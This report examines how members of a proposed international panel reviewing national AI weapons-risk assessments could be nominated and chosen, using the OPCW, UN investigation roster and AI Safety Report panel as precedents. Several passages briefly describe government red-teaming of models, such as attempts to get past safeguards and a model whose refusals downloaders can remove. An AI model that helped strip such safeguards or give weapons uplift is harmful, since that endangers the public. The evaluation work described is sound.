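# Choosing the members of international panels that review AI weapons risks: nomination, selection and geographic balance

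## What a review panel for AI weapons risks does, and the choices made in seating one

A review panel for AI weapons risks would be a group of experts from several countries who examine national weapons-risk assessments and report on their quality. A weapons-risk assessment is a government's written judgement of how much the AI systems available in or from its country help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or carry out cyberattacks. Other governments have reason to care about that judgement, since a model released in one country can reach users in the rest, but they have few means of checking it. A panel would check it for all of them. No such panel exists yet, so the evidence on how to fill one comes mostly from international bodies that do somewhat different work.

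### What an assessment contains

The British and American governments already test AI models and publish some of their findings, which give a fair idea of what a weapons-risk assessment would contain. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in 2023, has studied more than 30 systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, lists the methods: automatically graded question sets, long tasks such as writing a laboratory protocol, simulated networks for the model to break into, attempts by specialists to get past a model's safeguards, and "uplift" studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. In one uplift study, non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet.

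The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a Chinese model that anyone can download. CAISI assessed the model's overall ability, cyber ability, resistance to hijacking and safeguards, and compared its own findings in each area with any results the developer had reported. The model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working software exploits, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

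A reviewer would probably start by checking what CAISI's tests measured. Its biology test "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy", so a model could score highly with detailed answers that would not work. CAISI calls its safeguard results a lower bound because it tested the model with its trained-in refusals intact, and anyone who downloads the model can remove them. A reviewer would also ask why GLM-5.2 received two different scores on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks. CAISI's assessment gives it 21.4 per cent, while *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published two weeks later, gives it 24 per cent. The difference may well have a mundane explanation, such as different settings.

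### What a foreign reviewer would do with it

The reviewer would read the evidence, question its authors and judge whether the conclusions follow. The best working example comes from the private sector. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of a risk report by the AI company Anthropic that deals with models automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a version of the report with five passages withheld from the public, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The reviewers tried to mark each place where their conclusions relied on non-public evidence. The review had some effect on the report. In the accompanying summary (METR, 2026), the reviewers wrote that they expected the public version to change along the lines they described. Anthropic agreed to give METR access, but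 a government might not do the same for foreign reviewers.

For chemistry and biology, reviewers could work from a checklist. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, consulted 23 experts and set out what a report on tests of an AI model's chemical or biological dangers must disclose before an outsider can judge it. The report must state which threat the test addresses, what result would rule the danger in or out, how many questions there were and who graded them, which version of the model was tested and with which safeguards switched on, how humans did on the same test, and what evidence would show the conclusion to be wrong. The checklist covers only the quality of the reporting, so a report can meet every item and still describe a poor test. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it with AI companies in mind, but others could use the same questions.

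In a hypothetical case before a panel, a country reports that its leading model gives little help to a would-be poisoner. Government chemists asked the model 200 questions about making and handling toxic chemicals, and it answered 60 (30 per cent) correctly. A group of chemists with doctorates scored 45 per cent. The government concludes that the model knows less than a chemist and therefore adds little to the danger.

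A reviewer from abroad reads the annex and asks how many of the 140 answers marked wrong were mistakes. The ministry replies that its staff counted the model's 90 refusals as wrong. So the model answered 110 questions and got 60 right, about 55 per cent, which is better than the chemists did. This does not prove the model is dangerous, because it may have refused the hardest questions. But a poisoner who gets round the refusals will have a more capable model than the headline figure implies, so the reviewer asks the ministry to run the test again with the safeguards off.

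The reviewer also questions the comparison with chemists, because the poisoner in the ministry's scenario is not one. The test should measure how much further this person gets with the model than with a search engine, which an uplift study would do and a quiz does not. The reviewer concludes that the ministry may be right about its model but that its evidence does not show this.

A reviewer has to see the test questions, and questions about making poisons are themselves sensitive. UK AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks, and before the trends report it had mostly shared its results within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. There is also a legal risk. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes a warning from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a survey of research on AI risks,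 that researchers who study how AI can help with weapons, or publish such studies, may inadvertently violate national security laws or treaties. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that companies give the sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and print that party's statement in the public report. If a government wrote the assessment, the third party would have to be foreign or international, so choosing a reviewer also means deciding who learns how a state tests for AI weapons risks.

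### Whether any treaty body does this

As of early December 2026, no treaty body appears to review national weapons-risk assessments, though this is inferred from not finding one. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) covers the year's main international meetings and institutions on AI, including those of the UN and the G7 and the World AI Cooperation Organization that China is setting up. None of those it describes has this task.

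Several existing bodies and arrangements come close to being a review panel for AI weapons risks. A working group at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, advised the organisation itself in OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The UN AI Panel, 40 experts whom the General Assembly appointed in February 2026, assesses existing research and, according to the United Nations, covers only the non-military domain. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, but they did so outside any treaty and judged the model itself, not a Chinese government assessment of it. China and the United States agreed in September on a channel for handling AI incidents, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported.

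The Biological Weapons Convention is the obvious gap. It has no formal verification arrangements, and its members have spent four years negotiating a mechanism for scientific advice, among other measures. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports by the independent observer Richard Guthrie, found that delegations had settled 93.5 per cent of the draft text, formally or informally, by the end of August. But the group works by consensus, and Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the next session for 7–11 December 2026, the last before the group's mandate expires. Even an agreement would not produce a review panel of the kind described here. At an August meeting on the mechanism's design held by UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, the speakers agreed that the mechanism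 should remain strictly advisory.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on openly downloadable AI models, suggests that bodies like the OPCW could harmonise the methods countries use to assess threats. This would make the assessments easier to compare, but it would not provide anyone to check them. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have the United States and China run separate verification efforts, so they would not need to agree on common reviewers.

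### Summarising, advising and judging

The existing bodies summarise science or advise an organisation. Judging a particular state's work is a different task, and it calls for different people.

Some bodies, such as the UN AI Panel and the International AI Safety Report, summarise published research for everyone's benefit. They need members with a wide range of knowledge, and one weak member among 40 does limited damage. No government risks being found at fault. The UN panel's co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations because, Tanner and colleagues report, they thought this would politicise the panel's evidence.

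Advisers to an organisation assess what a technology means for its work. The OPCW's working group, for example, asked what AI makes possible now that was not possible before (OPCW, 2026). Members need to know the organisation's work as well as the science. The organisation wants their advice but can ignore it. In Trieste in February 2024, the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of some 150 academies of science, engineering and medicine, rehearsed the same task for the bioweapons treaty. Experts from around the world simulated an advisory meeting on AI and biosecurity, according to the partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024).

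A review of a state's work may reflect badly on a named government. The reviewer in the poisoner case needed enough experience of running such tests to suspect the refusals. The ministry had to trust that person with its questions, and other governments have to believe the verdict, especially when it is favourable. These requirements conflict, because the expert a rival government would believe is quite likely to be the one the ministry least wants to let in.

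Most of the existing evidence on seating international experts comes from panels that summarise and advise. It should be reasonably useful for predicting how a selection rule shapes a panel's membership, but much less useful for predicting whether a state will tolerate that membership when its own work is under review.

### Four decisions in one

"Choosing the panel" runs together four decisions: who may put names forward, who picks, who may object, and which limits bind the list.

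Nominating someone means putting their name forward, which does not by itself give them a seat. Governments, academies or anyone who answers an open call may have the right to nominate. That right may also carry some responsibility for the nominee's conduct. CBW Events recorded that delegates at the bioweapons talks in August 2026 asked whether a state is at fault if the expert it nominated hides a conflict of interest, but they did not settle the question. A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal tie that could bias a member or reasonably appear to.

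Appointment is the decision to give a named person a seat. The head of a secretariat or a committee of scientists may make this decision, or the member states may vote on it.

A government can block a single candidate if states consider the names one at a time, but if they receive a slate, a complete list that they accept or reject as a whole, it has to get the whole list rejected to stop one person. The UN Secretary-General put forward the 40 names for the UN AI Panel as a single list.

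Limits on the picker can concern skills, employers, sex or nationality, and very often concern region. The UN fills many elected posts through five regional groups: Africa, Asia-Pacific, Eastern Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Western Europe and Others. The last includes countries such as Canada and Australia. Global South is a looser term for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific, and it does not match the UN groups. Japan, for example, belongs to the Asia-Pacific group, so a panel can fill its Asia-Pacific seats without adding anyone from the Global South.

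Small differences in wording determine how strict a limit is. In the August talks, Niger wanted experts to be chosen "reflecting" equitable geographical representation, not "with due reflection of" it, because the shorter phrase describes a result rather than an aspiration. Many delegations supported Niger's preference for "representation" over "distribution" in the same passage. The United States was the only delegation that did not join a consensus on the text.

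Another common rule is that members serve in a personal capacity, which means they speak as individual experts and not for a government or employer. The rule does not specify who pays their salaries. UNIDIR notes that the 25 members of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board serve on these terms, and negotiators on the bioweapons mechanism agreed on the same principle long ago.

Two hypothetical panels show how much depends on who picks the members. Each panel has ten seats, and any member state may nominate up to two people. Both panels are chosen from the same 70 nominees, 15 of whom have themselves tested AI models for dangerous abilities. The head of the secretariat picks Panel A and wants people who have done such testing. For Panel B, each regional group picks two members.

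| Regional group | Names put forward | Of these, experienced testers | Seats on Panel A | Seats on Panel B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Asia-Pacific | 16 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Eastern Europe | 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 9 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Western Europe and Others | 26 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 70 | 15 | 10 | 10 |

All ten members of Panel A have tested models, and none of them comes from Africa or Latin America. Panel B has members from every region but at most five testers, and it reaches five only if the groups that have testers choose them over other candidates, such as a retired ambassador who is next in line. Letting the groups pick also imposes a regional limit without stating one, which is one reason the decisions are so easy to confuse. A head of secretariat explicitly ordered to take two members from each region would produce something close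 to Panel B, though probably with all five testers.

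## Seats filled by governments' nominees

The simplest way to fill a panel is pure state nomination, in which each government names one person and that person gets a seat. Nobody reviews the choice, so a government can name someone because of family ties to a minister.

Under a similar but looser rule, governments nominate candidates and someone else chooses among them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) handles government nominations this way, as does the OPCW for its Scientific Advisory Board.

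### The AI safety report's advisory panel

The International AI Safety Report fills its Expert Advisory Panel entirely by nomination. The governments that attended the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, commissioned the report, and each could name one panel member. The first panel had 32 members, from 30 countries, the EU and the UN, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *International expert panel for AI Safety report unveiled*. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, later got a seat.

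These members have little power. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first report. The chair, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, picks the writers and has the final say on the report's scope, content and wording. The panel meets at least twice while a report is being written and comments on drafts. If its members cannot agree, Bengio decides, and anyone who still objects can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix. In the second report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a narrower role for the panel, which gave "technical feedback only". The writing team, which had more than 30 members, had full discretion over the content.

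The July 2025 membership list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* has 33 places. Australia's and the Philippines' were "awaiting nomination". The 2024 rules called for a review of the membership after each summit but gave the chair no power to fill a place that a government left open. Both countries are listed as nominators in the February 2026 report, so the gaps lasted only months.

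The list also shows whom governments choose when nobody checks. Of the 28 people whom countries had named, at least 15 worked for a government or a state agency, judging by their job titles. Four were academics, and two came from business, one of them a senior executive at Sony. (The Korean nominee has the same job title as the Nigerian one, down to the name of the ministry, which is presumably a copying error.)

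In 2024 the American seat belonged to a technology adviser to the commerce secretary, and by July 2025 to a lawyer in the same department. The United States was not among the 29 countries named as nominators in the 2026 report. Bengio confirmed that the US government had declined to back the report, although it had commented on earlier drafts. It is unclear whether the government disliked the content or was simply withdrawing from international commitments, as it did from the World Health Organization that January.

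The panel lost a member but carried on with little disruption. No rule required unanimity, and the writers did not depend on the US government for their knowledge of American AI. Several worked at American universities such as Stanford and Princeton, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the companies that reviewed drafts. The report did lose the endorsement of the country where most of the leading developers are based. The same decision would hurt a review panel more, because the panel would need the US government's own assessment of weapons risks, which academics cannot supply.

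### The UN's roster of investigators

The UN keeps a much longer list of government nominees for investigations of alleged chemical or biological attacks. The Secretary-General has no standing team for this work. Instead, member states nominate "qualified experts" to go into the field, "expert consultants" to advise the Secretary-General, and laboratories to analyse samples. In December 2025 the roster held 660 qualified experts, 131 consultants and 97 laboratories, according to UNODA's newsletter *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026).

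The regional totals for November 2024 come from *Investigation of Alleged Use of Biological Weapons* (Jakob, Kloth and Mergler, 2024). The column of experts per country is calculated from the paper's figures.

| Regional group | Qualified experts | Countries that named them | Experts per country | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 111 | 8 | 14 | 7 |
| Asia-Pacific | 133 | 16 | 8 | 21 |
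| Eastern Europe | 96 | 15 | 6 | 16 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 47 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Western Europe and Others | 250 | 19 | 13 | 47 |
| Total | 637 | 65 | 10 | 92 |

About a third of the UN's members had named a qualified expert. The African countries that took part named as many people each as the Western ones did, but only eight of Africa's 54 countries took part. The region's shortage therefore comes mainly from governments that name nobody.

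A place on the roster does not guarantee a place on a team. Any member state can report an alleged attack. Under the UN's 1989 guidelines, the Secretary-General should decide within 24 hours, if possible, whether to investigate on site, and send a team within another 48. The consultants help to assess the report. They also judge the qualifications of the experts on the roster and can recommend people for the mission. The Secretary-General then selects a core team with the right mix of specialties, preferably people who have already trained together, and appoints them directly. Any team member may add a personal view to the final report. The Security Council has no formal role in this process, so its permanent members cannot veto a mission or an appointment.

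Governments still have some influence over the choice. The consultants who vet the experts are themselves government nominees, and the UN contacts an expert under an arrangement with the state that nominated them. A listed expert may also be unavailable. UNODA runs a call-out exercise every year to see who responds, and governments can ask for their own experts' results and update their nominations.

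The UN's 2013 investigation in Syria, which Syria requested, shows how much freedom a pool can give the person choosing. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon appointed Åke Sellström, a Swedish scientist who had inspected Iraq's weapons programmes in the 1990s, to lead it, and a UN spokesman confirmed the next day that Syria had accepted him, according to the United Nations' *Highlights of the Noon Briefing* (2013). Ban also barred experts from the five permanent members of the Security Council, Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States, as Seed Daily's *UN excludes major powers from Syria chemical arms inquiry* reported. Under pure nomination, all five countries would have had a seat by right. Russia had wanted to take part. Its ambassador told reporters that he did "not fully share this kind of attitude", but that an objective team mattered most, according to The Local (2013).

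The team confirmed the use of chemical weapons in four of the seven alleged attacks it examined. But the investigation was an imperfect test of the roster, because the OPCW made its resources available to Ban, as CBW Events' *Syria Chronology* (2018) records. No equivalent organisation exists to help with biological weapons, and the UN has never investigated an alleged biological attack outside an exercise.

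### A science body for the Biological Weapons Convention

A body advising the bioweapons treaty's members on science could be either a committee open to every member state (187 in November 2024) or a small group of perhaps 20 or 30 people, who would have to be selected.

The open committee is attractive because no state can complain of being excluded. It also avoids the question of who would choose the members. The OPCW has a Director-General who can appoint a board, but the bioweapons treaty has no comparable organisation. The Trench's *Constructive ambiguity, or the insertion of science review in the CWC*, an analysis from before the treaty's 2022 review conference, found no political consensus that the treaty needs one. Negotiations failed on the 2001 draft protocol, which would have created such an organisation, and even that draft left the science board for the organisation's members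 to decide on later.

The case for a small group is that a committee of 187 could hardly write anything. Its members might also come with instructions from their governments, and if they worked by consensus, as the treaty's negotiators do, a single state could hold up a finding about AI and pathogens. Most seats might well stay empty. If states filled them at the rate they name experts to the UN roster, about 60 members would attend, more than half of them from the Eastern European and Western groups. With a small group, however, well over 100 governments would have to trust a report that none of their own experts helped write.

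Negotiators could also combine the two, with a small group writing drafts and an open meeting discussing them. The AI safety report already works roughly this way. Bengio chooses the writers who draft it, and the governments' nominees comment.

As of early December 2026, the treaty's members have adopted none of these designs. The draft text seems to provide for some kind of selected group, because there were arguments in August over how the choice of experts should reflect the regions, and an open committee would not need such a rule. The negotiators still have to agree on that text at their December session.

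### Whether states cooperate with people they chose

The main argument for state nomination is that governments cooperate with people they have chosen. A ministry that sent its own chemist to a panel has someone it can call to explain the panel's reasoning and vouch for its good faith. The British government expected the AI panel's members to play this role by promoting the report's findings in their own countries.

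The United States had a nominee on the panel and could comment on the drafts, but it still declined to back the result, which counts against the premise that a seat wins a government's support. China stayed on the panel, with the same nominee in July 2025 as in 2024, but it had little at stake in a survey of published research. At most, this suggests that a seat gives a government a reason to keep reading drafts.

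The evidence from the UN roster is mixed. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs cites its nominations as part of its active support for the mechanism, and China ran two rounds of quality tests for the roster's laboratories, in 2022 and 2024. Russia has the same right to nominate but has spent years trying to change the mechanism. In 2020 it proposed a General Assembly resolution under which states would have dealt with any alleged biological attack only through the bioweapons treaty, and so through the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. The draft failed by 67 votes to 31, with 63 abstentions, according to Jakob and colleagues. Two milder versions failed in the following years. Russia's complaint was about who can start an investigation and under which procedures, so more seats for Russian experts would not have resolved it.

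A more basic problem with applying the premise to a review panel is that a state under review would need to cooperate with members it did not choose. If 30 governments name one reviewer each, every government has to accept 29 chosen by others. Its own nominee would probably have to stand aside during its assessment, leaving a panel chosen entirely by foreign governments. In Syria the government accepted a team leader it had not nominated, perhaps because it had asked for the inquiry and expected to benefit from it. Even so, five months passed between the start of the inquiry and the day the team left for Syria.

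### Whether governments know who the experts are

The other argument is that governments can identify experts who publish little. People in defence laboratories and intelligence agencies hold much of the knowledge needed to judge a weapons-risk assessment, but an outside committee that searched the scientific literature would miss many of them. Their governments also know which of them hold security clearances, and can release them for the work.

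Governments probably do know who their experts are, but they may not nominate them. Few members of the AI panel have job titles that suggest any experience with weapons. That was reasonable for a report that also covers jobs and the reliability of AI systems, but it means the panel is no evidence that governments will send their weapons specialists when asked for "an expert".

The UN's 1989 guidelines are more precise, listing the fields of expertise that nominees should cover. In its yearly request to governments, UNODA also names the skills it particularly wants, and the consultants then check the nominations. Governments have nominated hundreds of people this way, but their quality is hard to judge because UNODA keeps their names and nationalities secret. According to Jakob and colleagues, it does so for security and because some governments asked it to.

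Governments can also name only the experts they have. In *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria*, Sellström writes that inspection bodies often recruit from the West because experienced people "cannot be found everywhere", and that this adds to distrust elsewhere. Surely even fewer people have tested whether AI models can help with weapons, and a government without any would have to nominate someone without that experience or nobody.

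Security clearances are of limited help on an international panel. A French clearance does not entitle a chemist to read Indian secrets, so a panel would need its own agreement on access, whoever its members were. A cleared reviewer may also be unable to explain a doubt about a foreign assessment without revealing what their own government knows.

### Loyal nominees and empty seats

Critics of state nomination object that it rewards loyalty. They argue that a minister who can nominate anyone has good reason to choose someone who will not embarrass the ministry over an independent-minded professor who might. More than half of the countries' nominees on the AI panel are on the public payroll as officials or advisers, which fits this account.

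Governments may also have nominated officials for practical reasons. Officials are easy to find, can take on the work as part of their jobs, and are well placed to promote a report inside a government. They can also be experts, as the British nominee was a department's chief scientific adviser. It is unknown whether the officials' comments on the drafts were any more political than the professors'. Because Bengio controlled the text, a nominee loyal to their government could do little harm. But if the members of a review panel wrote the verdict themselves, the same officials would have to decide whether to criticise a government with which their own might be negotiating over trade.

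When panel members are chosen from a pool of nominees, governments have less incentive to offer only loyalists, who might all be passed over. This works only if the pool has enough good candidates, and the UN's roster has just one laboratory from Latin America and the Caribbean.

Empty seats would probably be a bigger problem on a panel with a seat for every UN member than they were on the AI panel. That panel had two of its 33 places open in July 2025, and both governments later filled them, but its member countries had all been invited to a summit on AI and so were likely to be interested. About two thirds of governments have named no qualified expert to the roster. UNODA planned workshops for 2026 in the regions with few nominees, but it depends on donors to fund them and warned that funding had become less predictable.

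Governments also leave some seats empty on purpose. Under pure nomination, nobody else can fill such a seat, so a country with leading AI developers could leave a review panel without any member from that country. A pool does not fully solve this if only governments may nominate, because a government that boycotts the panel can also withhold names from the pool. Whoever selects the members could still fill every seat with people from other countries, as Ban did in 2013 without any experts from the five permanent members.

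## Appointment by the head of a secretariat: the OPCW

At the OPCW, governments nominate scientists for the Scientific Advisory Board (SAB), and the Director-General chooses among them. The Director-General has more freedom in choosing members of the board's temporary working groups. One of these groups spent 2025 studying AI and chemical weapons, which makes it the closest existing body to a review panel for AI weapons risks.

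### How a scientist gets a seat on the board

The Chemical Weapons Convention makes the Director-General responsible for the board, but states took years to agree on what this meant. The Trench traces the idea of a board to a French proposal of 1987. From 1993 to 1997, the commission preparing for the treaty's entry into force failed to write the board's terms of reference because its members disagreed about the Director-General's role. The states settled the terms in December 1997, seven months after the treaty took effect. Iran, Pakistan and Russia missed part of the debate because they had ratified too late to attend the first conference of members.

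Under the OPCW's *Terms of Reference of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2011), any member state may nominate one or more experts. The Director-General then appoints 25 of these nominees in consultation with the states. Only citizens of member states are eligible. Members serve in a personal capacity for three years and may serve two terms in a row.

OPCW's *Call for Nominations to the Scientific Advisory Board* (2024) describes the nomination process. Four members, from Austria, Chile, Iran and Nigeria, were due to leave at the end of 2024. On 15 January the secretariat invited each state to nominate up to two people by 31 August, and asked any state nominating two to include a woman. Every nominee needed the endorsement of the state's delegation in The Hague or of its national authority, the office that carries out the convention at home, and had to send a CV and a statement of up to 500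 words on what they would contribute. The secretariat then ran an "internal selection process", which it did not describe, and the Director-General made the final choice. The new members started in January 2025, about a year after the call for nominations.

Under the terms of reference, candidates should be "eminent persons" from research institutes, universities, chemical companies, or defence and military organisations. The Director-General is supposed to weigh their publications, professional experience and distinctions, and to prefer people who know both the science and how the convention works. In the 2024 call, the secretariat also named nine fields in which it particularly wanted expertise, including AI, biotoxins and forensic science.

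Consultations with the states must "result in a fair distribution of appointments from the regions", but the terms do not define "fair" or set a number of seats for any region. In practice the regions may have a customary share, though only two cases suggest this. Chile still had a member in 2025 after the Chilean member left, and a Malaysian joined as an Iranian left. Bernama (2024), Malaysia's national news agency, reported that the Malaysian was one of seven members from Asia.

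This is a mixed method, because governments nominate candidates and the Director-General then chooses among them. If the board needs someone who has run an uplift study and no government nominates such a person, the Director-General cannot appoint one, even if many work in universities. But a government cannot insist on its nominee, as it could under pure nomination, and the Director-General can pass over a country altogether.

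### Who sits on the board

The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025) names the 23 members who took part in the April 2025 session. The table counts them by the country of their institution and places Türkiye in the Western group, where it votes at the UN.

| Regional group | Members | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 3 | Algeria, South Africa, Tunisia |
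| Asia-Pacific | 7 | China, India, Malaysia, Pakistan, Philippines, Saudi Arabia, South Korea |
| Eastern Europe | 2 | Bulgaria, Croatia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3 | Argentina, Brazil, Chile |
| Western Europe and Others | 8 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Sweden, Türkiye, United Kingdom, United States |
| Absent and unnamed | 2 | Unknown |
| Total | 25 | |

The United States and China both had members. None of the 23 was from a Russian institution, but one of the two absentees could have been. If Bernama's figure is right, the table includes all the Asian members, so the absentees came from other regions, possibly Eastern Europe. The membership has changed since then, because seven members were due to leave at the end of 2025.

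No country has more than one member on the board, and in 2017 the members also came from 25 different states (OPCW, 2017). The terms of reference do not require this, so it looks like a custom. It stops any one country from dominating the board but leaves a second excellent American or Chinese chemist little chance of a seat.

At least nine of the 23 members worked for a defence or military body, or had retired from one. ExecutiveGov reported that Robert Kristovich, the American member, was leading a team that assessed emerging chemical threats for the US military when he joined. The Indian and Pakistani members both came from their countries' defence research organisations. The AI safety report's panel left it unclear whether governments would nominate weapons specialists, but the SAB's membership suggests that they will, at least when the request is specific and the work is advisory. A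 defence ministry that sends a chemist to advise the Director-General gives up some of that chemist's time, but sending one to a review panel might also mean exposing the ministry's own methods in discussion.

The board also has its own substitute for national security clearances. Each member signs a secrecy agreement with the Director-General, and the OPCW's confidentiality policy applies to everyone. The board meets in closed session, and only staff whom the Director-General has cleared may assist when it handles confidential material. A review panel could copy these rules quite easily, but they would not oblige governments to share information, only protect what they chose to share.

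### The working group on AI

The Director-General, in consultation with the board, can set up a temporary working group to study a particular question. The group's members may come from the lists that states provide, but the board or any board member may also suggest people. An expert can therefore join without a government's nomination, provided he or she is a citizen of a member state.

In July 2024, Fernando Arias, then Director-General, announced a group on AI. It started on 1 January 2025 with a one-year mandate. Such groups often run for two years, according to Hotchkiss and Clapham, but the shorter mandate suited a subject that was changing quickly.

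The OPCW report on the group's work lists 15 members and their employers. The fields in the table are approximate and based on the members' roles in the group and known areas of research. An asterisk marks the three members who also sat on the SAB.

| Member | Employer | Country of employer | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roy Forbes | University of the Witwatersrand | South Africa | Data curation and protection |
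| Matthew Gaunt | University of Cambridge | United Kingdom | Synthetic chemistry |
| Anya Gryn'ova | University of Birmingham | United Kingdom | Computational chemistry |
| Jason Hein | University of British Columbia | Canada | Automated laboratories |
| Keunhong Jeong* | Korea Military Academy | South Korea | Chemical data prediction and sensors |
| Anneli Kruve | Stockholm University | Sweden | Analytical chemistry |
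| Michael Kuiper | Google DeepMind | United Kingdom | AI for chemical synthesis |
| Arthur Li | Chemical.AI | Canada | Software for chemists |
| Imee Su Martinez* | University of the Philippines | Philippines | Chemistry |
| José Medina-Franco | National Autonomous University of Mexico | Mexico | Cheminformatics |
| Hajar Mousannif | Cadi Ayyad University | Morocco | AI for designing molecules |
| Catharina Müller-Buschbaum* | Accenture | Germany | Chemical industry |
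| Günter Povoden | Austrian Armed Forces | Austria | Simulation and training |
| Molly Strausbaugh | CAS | United States | Chemical information |
| Tongning Wu | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | China | AI industry and policy |

The wider discretion brought in people the board lacked. Twelve of the 15 came from outside the board, although the secretariat had asked governments for AI experts a year earlier. It is not public how many of the 12 were nominated by a government and how many were suggested by the board.

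The group was strong on chemistry and on software for chemists, but had less of the expertise a review panel would need most. Only one member worked for a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, and none came from the British or American institutes that test such models for dangerous abilities. The same 15 people would also be of little use for judging an assessment of AI and cyberattacks, or of AI and pathogens.

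Günter Povoden's case shows how flexible the system is. His second term on the board, the last the rules allowed, ended on 31 December 2024. The AI group's mandate began the next day, and he led one of its four subgroups. This let the Director-General keep an experienced military specialist who could no longer serve on the board. A Director-General could also use this route to keep a favourite in place for years.

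The OPCW also applied its rules on chairs loosely. The board's chair is meant to appoint a working group's chair, with the Director-General's approval, but according to the AI group's terms of reference, the Director-General appointed Müller-Buschbaum. The rules also require the group's chair to be a board member. Müller-Buschbaum was one, but when she could not attend the September 2025 meeting, it was run by the vice-chair, Mousannif, who was not on the board, according to OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025). These departures seem to have caused no trouble, and an advisory group can tolerate some informality. But a government facing a critical review would have strong reason to look for such departures and use them to discredit the verdict.

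### Where the members came from

Nine of the 15 members worked in Western Europe or North America, three in Asia, two in Africa, one in Latin America and none in Eastern Europe. The Western share was 60 per cent, against about 35 per cent of the board members named in April 2025. Two factors may explain the difference. The "fair distribution" rule covers the board but not its working groups, and this small group needed people who knew both AI and chemistry, many of whom work for universities and companies in rich countries. The figures cannot separate the two causes.

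The AI group's terms of reference did provide for regional variety among its guest speakers. The 14 speakers listed in the group's report included people from institutions in Brazil, China, Morocco and Poland, so all five regions had a speaker, although no member of the group worked for an institution in Eastern Europe. Inviting guest speakers is an easy way to widen a discussion, but the speakers do not write the group's conclusions.

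The group's report describes the members as representing 14 states, although their employers are in only 12 countries. The OPCW is probably counting citizenship instead. Kuiper works in Britain, but *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides by Hotchkiss and Mousannif, lists him as "of Australia". Counting him under Australia brings the total to 13, because two other members worked in Britain and keep it on the list. The fourteenth state is probably the home country of one of the other four members working in Britain or Canada, since only those countries could lose a member and still be on the list.

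Counting by citizenship follows from the eligibility rule, but it could mislead for a review panel. An Australian at Google DeepMind in Britain has a British workplace and an American parent company, and a government worried about bias would probably care more about those than about the person's citizenship. Counting by citizenship may also miss some variety, and the fourteenth state could even be in Eastern Europe.

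"Representing" is an odd word for people who serve in a personal capacity. It may just be loose drafting, but if the OPCW itself uses it, it is understandable that governments see a panel's members as delegates.

### Who paid, and who played host

The European Union and the United States paid for the group's activities, and China hosted its second meeting, in Shanghai in June 2025. The OPCW has limited money for the board. The 1997 decision funded travel to one meeting a year and allowed others only if they cost the organisation nothing, according to The Trench. Working groups that meet several times a year therefore need donors.

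Wu's own organisations hosted the Shanghai meeting: the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and a centre for AI cooperation among the BRICS countries, a group of emerging economies that includes China, Russia and India. OPCW's *Summary of the Second Meeting* (2025) records that Wu opened with an overview of AI in China and its regulation. This is ordinary hospitality for an advisory group, and it is mildly encouraging that American money and a Chinese venue supported the same project. A review panel could not accept either as easily, because the United States and China would be among the main countries whose assessments it had to judge.

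Donors can also withdraw funding. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, October 2026) reported that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. It is unclear whether this affects the SAB's working groups. A panel with a fixed share of its organisation's regular budget would avoid this uncertainty.

### What the group concluded about misuse

The group's report, published in March 2026, found that AI tools that speed up legitimate chemistry could also reduce the time and expertise needed to design or modify toxic chemicals. It gave particular attention to automated laboratories. If software plans the work and machines carry it out, possibly for a customer in another country, a weapons programme needs fewer skilled chemists. Inspectors may then miss the programme because the signs they usually look for would change.

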